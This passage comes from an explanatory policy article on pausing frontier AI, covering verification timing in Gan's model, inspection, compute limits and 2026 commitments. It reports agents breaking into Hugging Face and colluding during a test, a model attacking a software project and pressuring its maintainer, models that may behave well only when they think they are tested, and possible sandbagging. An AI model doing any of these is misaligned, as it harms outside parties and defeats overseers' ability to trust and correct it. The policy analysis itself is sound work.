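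At the start of a pause, a lagging country that cheated would need 12 months to catch up, so inspectors have a year to detect it. But both countries keep adding chips, so after two years a secret programme could catch up in less than six months, and inspectors would have to work about twice as fast. In the example, the burden of faster inspection outweighs the benefits of the agreement after 18.9 months.

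| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement is worth keeping |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never worth starting |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The country that discovers cheating needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| The lagging country has as much computing power as the leader | Never worth starting |

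Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts. The dates also depend on how dangerous a race would be. With the 75 per cent risk from the AI Futures Project's scenario, the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so deadly that a country would prefer to let the other cheat, and its threat to restart would therefore not be believable.

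The AI Futures Project's plan includes a five-year pause, and MIRI's treaty would last indefinitely. Either would need a way to keep the response time from shrinking. In the model, it shrinks because computing power grows, so the treaty could limit the production of chips as well as their use. The AI Futures Project instead suggests "mutually assured compute destruction", under which a country that broke the agreement could expect to lose its computing power. The threat might deter cheating, but advocates of a stop have to count the risk that a false alarm could start a conflict between nuclear powers.

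### What could inspectors check?

Some rules are much easier to check than others. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan lists what a regulator would have to observe for each. To check a complete pause, the regulator only has to confirm that no computing power goes into training or improving models. To check minimum shares, it has to know what each part of the computing power is used for. To check a risk cap, it has to know the risk itself, which it can only estimate.

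Safety research is especially hard to separate from research that makes AI more capable, because many projects do both. The AI Futures Project would therefore make companies publish the work they count as safety research. A company that used computing power meant for safety research to make its models more capable would then pay for the work alone but share the results with its competitors. Companies might also make their models do badly on tests to hide how fast they are progressing, but the group thinks auditors with wide access could usually detect this.

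An international agreement needs stronger checks, because a government can hide a data centre or tamper with equipment more easily than a company can. Under the AI Futures Project's plan, as Gan describes it, both countries would declare their computing power, let inspectors count the chips, and train models only in audited data centres. Inspections may reveal military or commercial secrets, a risk that Gan's model leaves out.

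Even perfect knowledge of training runs might not be enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that better algorithms have contributed more to recent gains in capability than larger training runs. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

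A fixed limit on training becomes weaker every year because algorithms become more efficient. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that their efficiency increases about sixfold each year. At that rate, a company limited to 10^24 operations could after about two and a half years train a model that would have taken 10^26 operations at the start. MIRI's draft tries to prevent this by restricting research as well, but inspectors would find it much harder to detect new ideas than to count chips.

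Kaplan's point is a weaker objection to limits on all the computing power a company uses for research. Researchers need computing power to test new algorithms, and Kaplan still calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Such a limit would slow work on better algorithms as well as larger models, but a company could still use discoveries it had already made.

### Did the warnings of 2026 work?

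Two incidents in July 2026 show how developers respond to the kind of warning managed deployment depends on. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in its August report that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with each other and about 700 had joined the attack. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, an Anthropic model attacked a real software project and tried to pressure its maintainer.

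These incidents were useful warnings because they revealed behaviour the developers did not want and outside investigators could study them. But both happened during tests, so rules that apply only when a company releases a model would not have prevented them. Managed deployment would have to cover what companies do with models internally.

A disaster may also follow a warning in less time than most legislatures take to pass a major law. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months of his September essay, a similar but more capable group of agents could take control of computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

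Companies did respond. Amodei cited the Hugging Face attack as one of two reasons for wanting to slow down, and Anthropic has since begun working with evaluators inside the company. It is less clear whether the models became safer. When the UK institute repeated its test, newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. They may have learned to behave better, or they may behave well only when they think they are being tested.

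A government can also act on a warning by withdrawing a model. In June 2026, *AI #173*, a commentator's newsletter, reported that Anthropic's Fable model had been offline for seven days. The Trump administration wanted Anthropic to block a way around Fable's safeguards before the model returned. The commentator thought this impossible, because a model that can write secure code can also attack insecure code. The case shows that a government can react within days but may demand a repair that nobody knows how to make.

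### What governments have agreed to

The main American commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. As Gan describes it, each company will monitor its models, set up an internal team to check that the controls work, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. Reuters reported in December that the companies had until the end of the month to form the teams and hire the auditors.

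The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and does not limit speed. It is a form of managed deployment, and in Gan's model it would not slow the race. The audits could still lower the risk by making companies do more or better safety research, but the companies would cancel part of the gain by advancing faster.

A legal duty to test models can be weak too. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed framework under which CAISI, an American government body, would have to evaluate every frontier model before release. CAISI would have no power to block a release, and a developer could release a model if its evaluation was late. The European Union has stronger powers: according to The Next Web, the European Commission has been able since August 2026 to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers.

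International commitments are at an earlier stage. The United States and China have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The hotline could help each country learn of a danger, but it would not let either check what the other is building.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that the two governments use their talks to write joint guidelines for rapid AI progress and to prepare ways of verifying compliance. Some of its staff doubt that a slowdown is justified yet. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues accept that companies are quickly automating AI research, but find it less clear how much this will speed up progress in AI capabilities. They still favour preparing, because a government can use the preparations later if the evidence becomes more worrying.

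The AI Futures Project thinks the American government could order a domestic pause today with almost no preparation. A pause that includes China would need inspectors, equipment and agreed procedures that do not yet exist. If governments wait for clear proof of danger before preparing these, they may not be able to arrange a joint pause in time.
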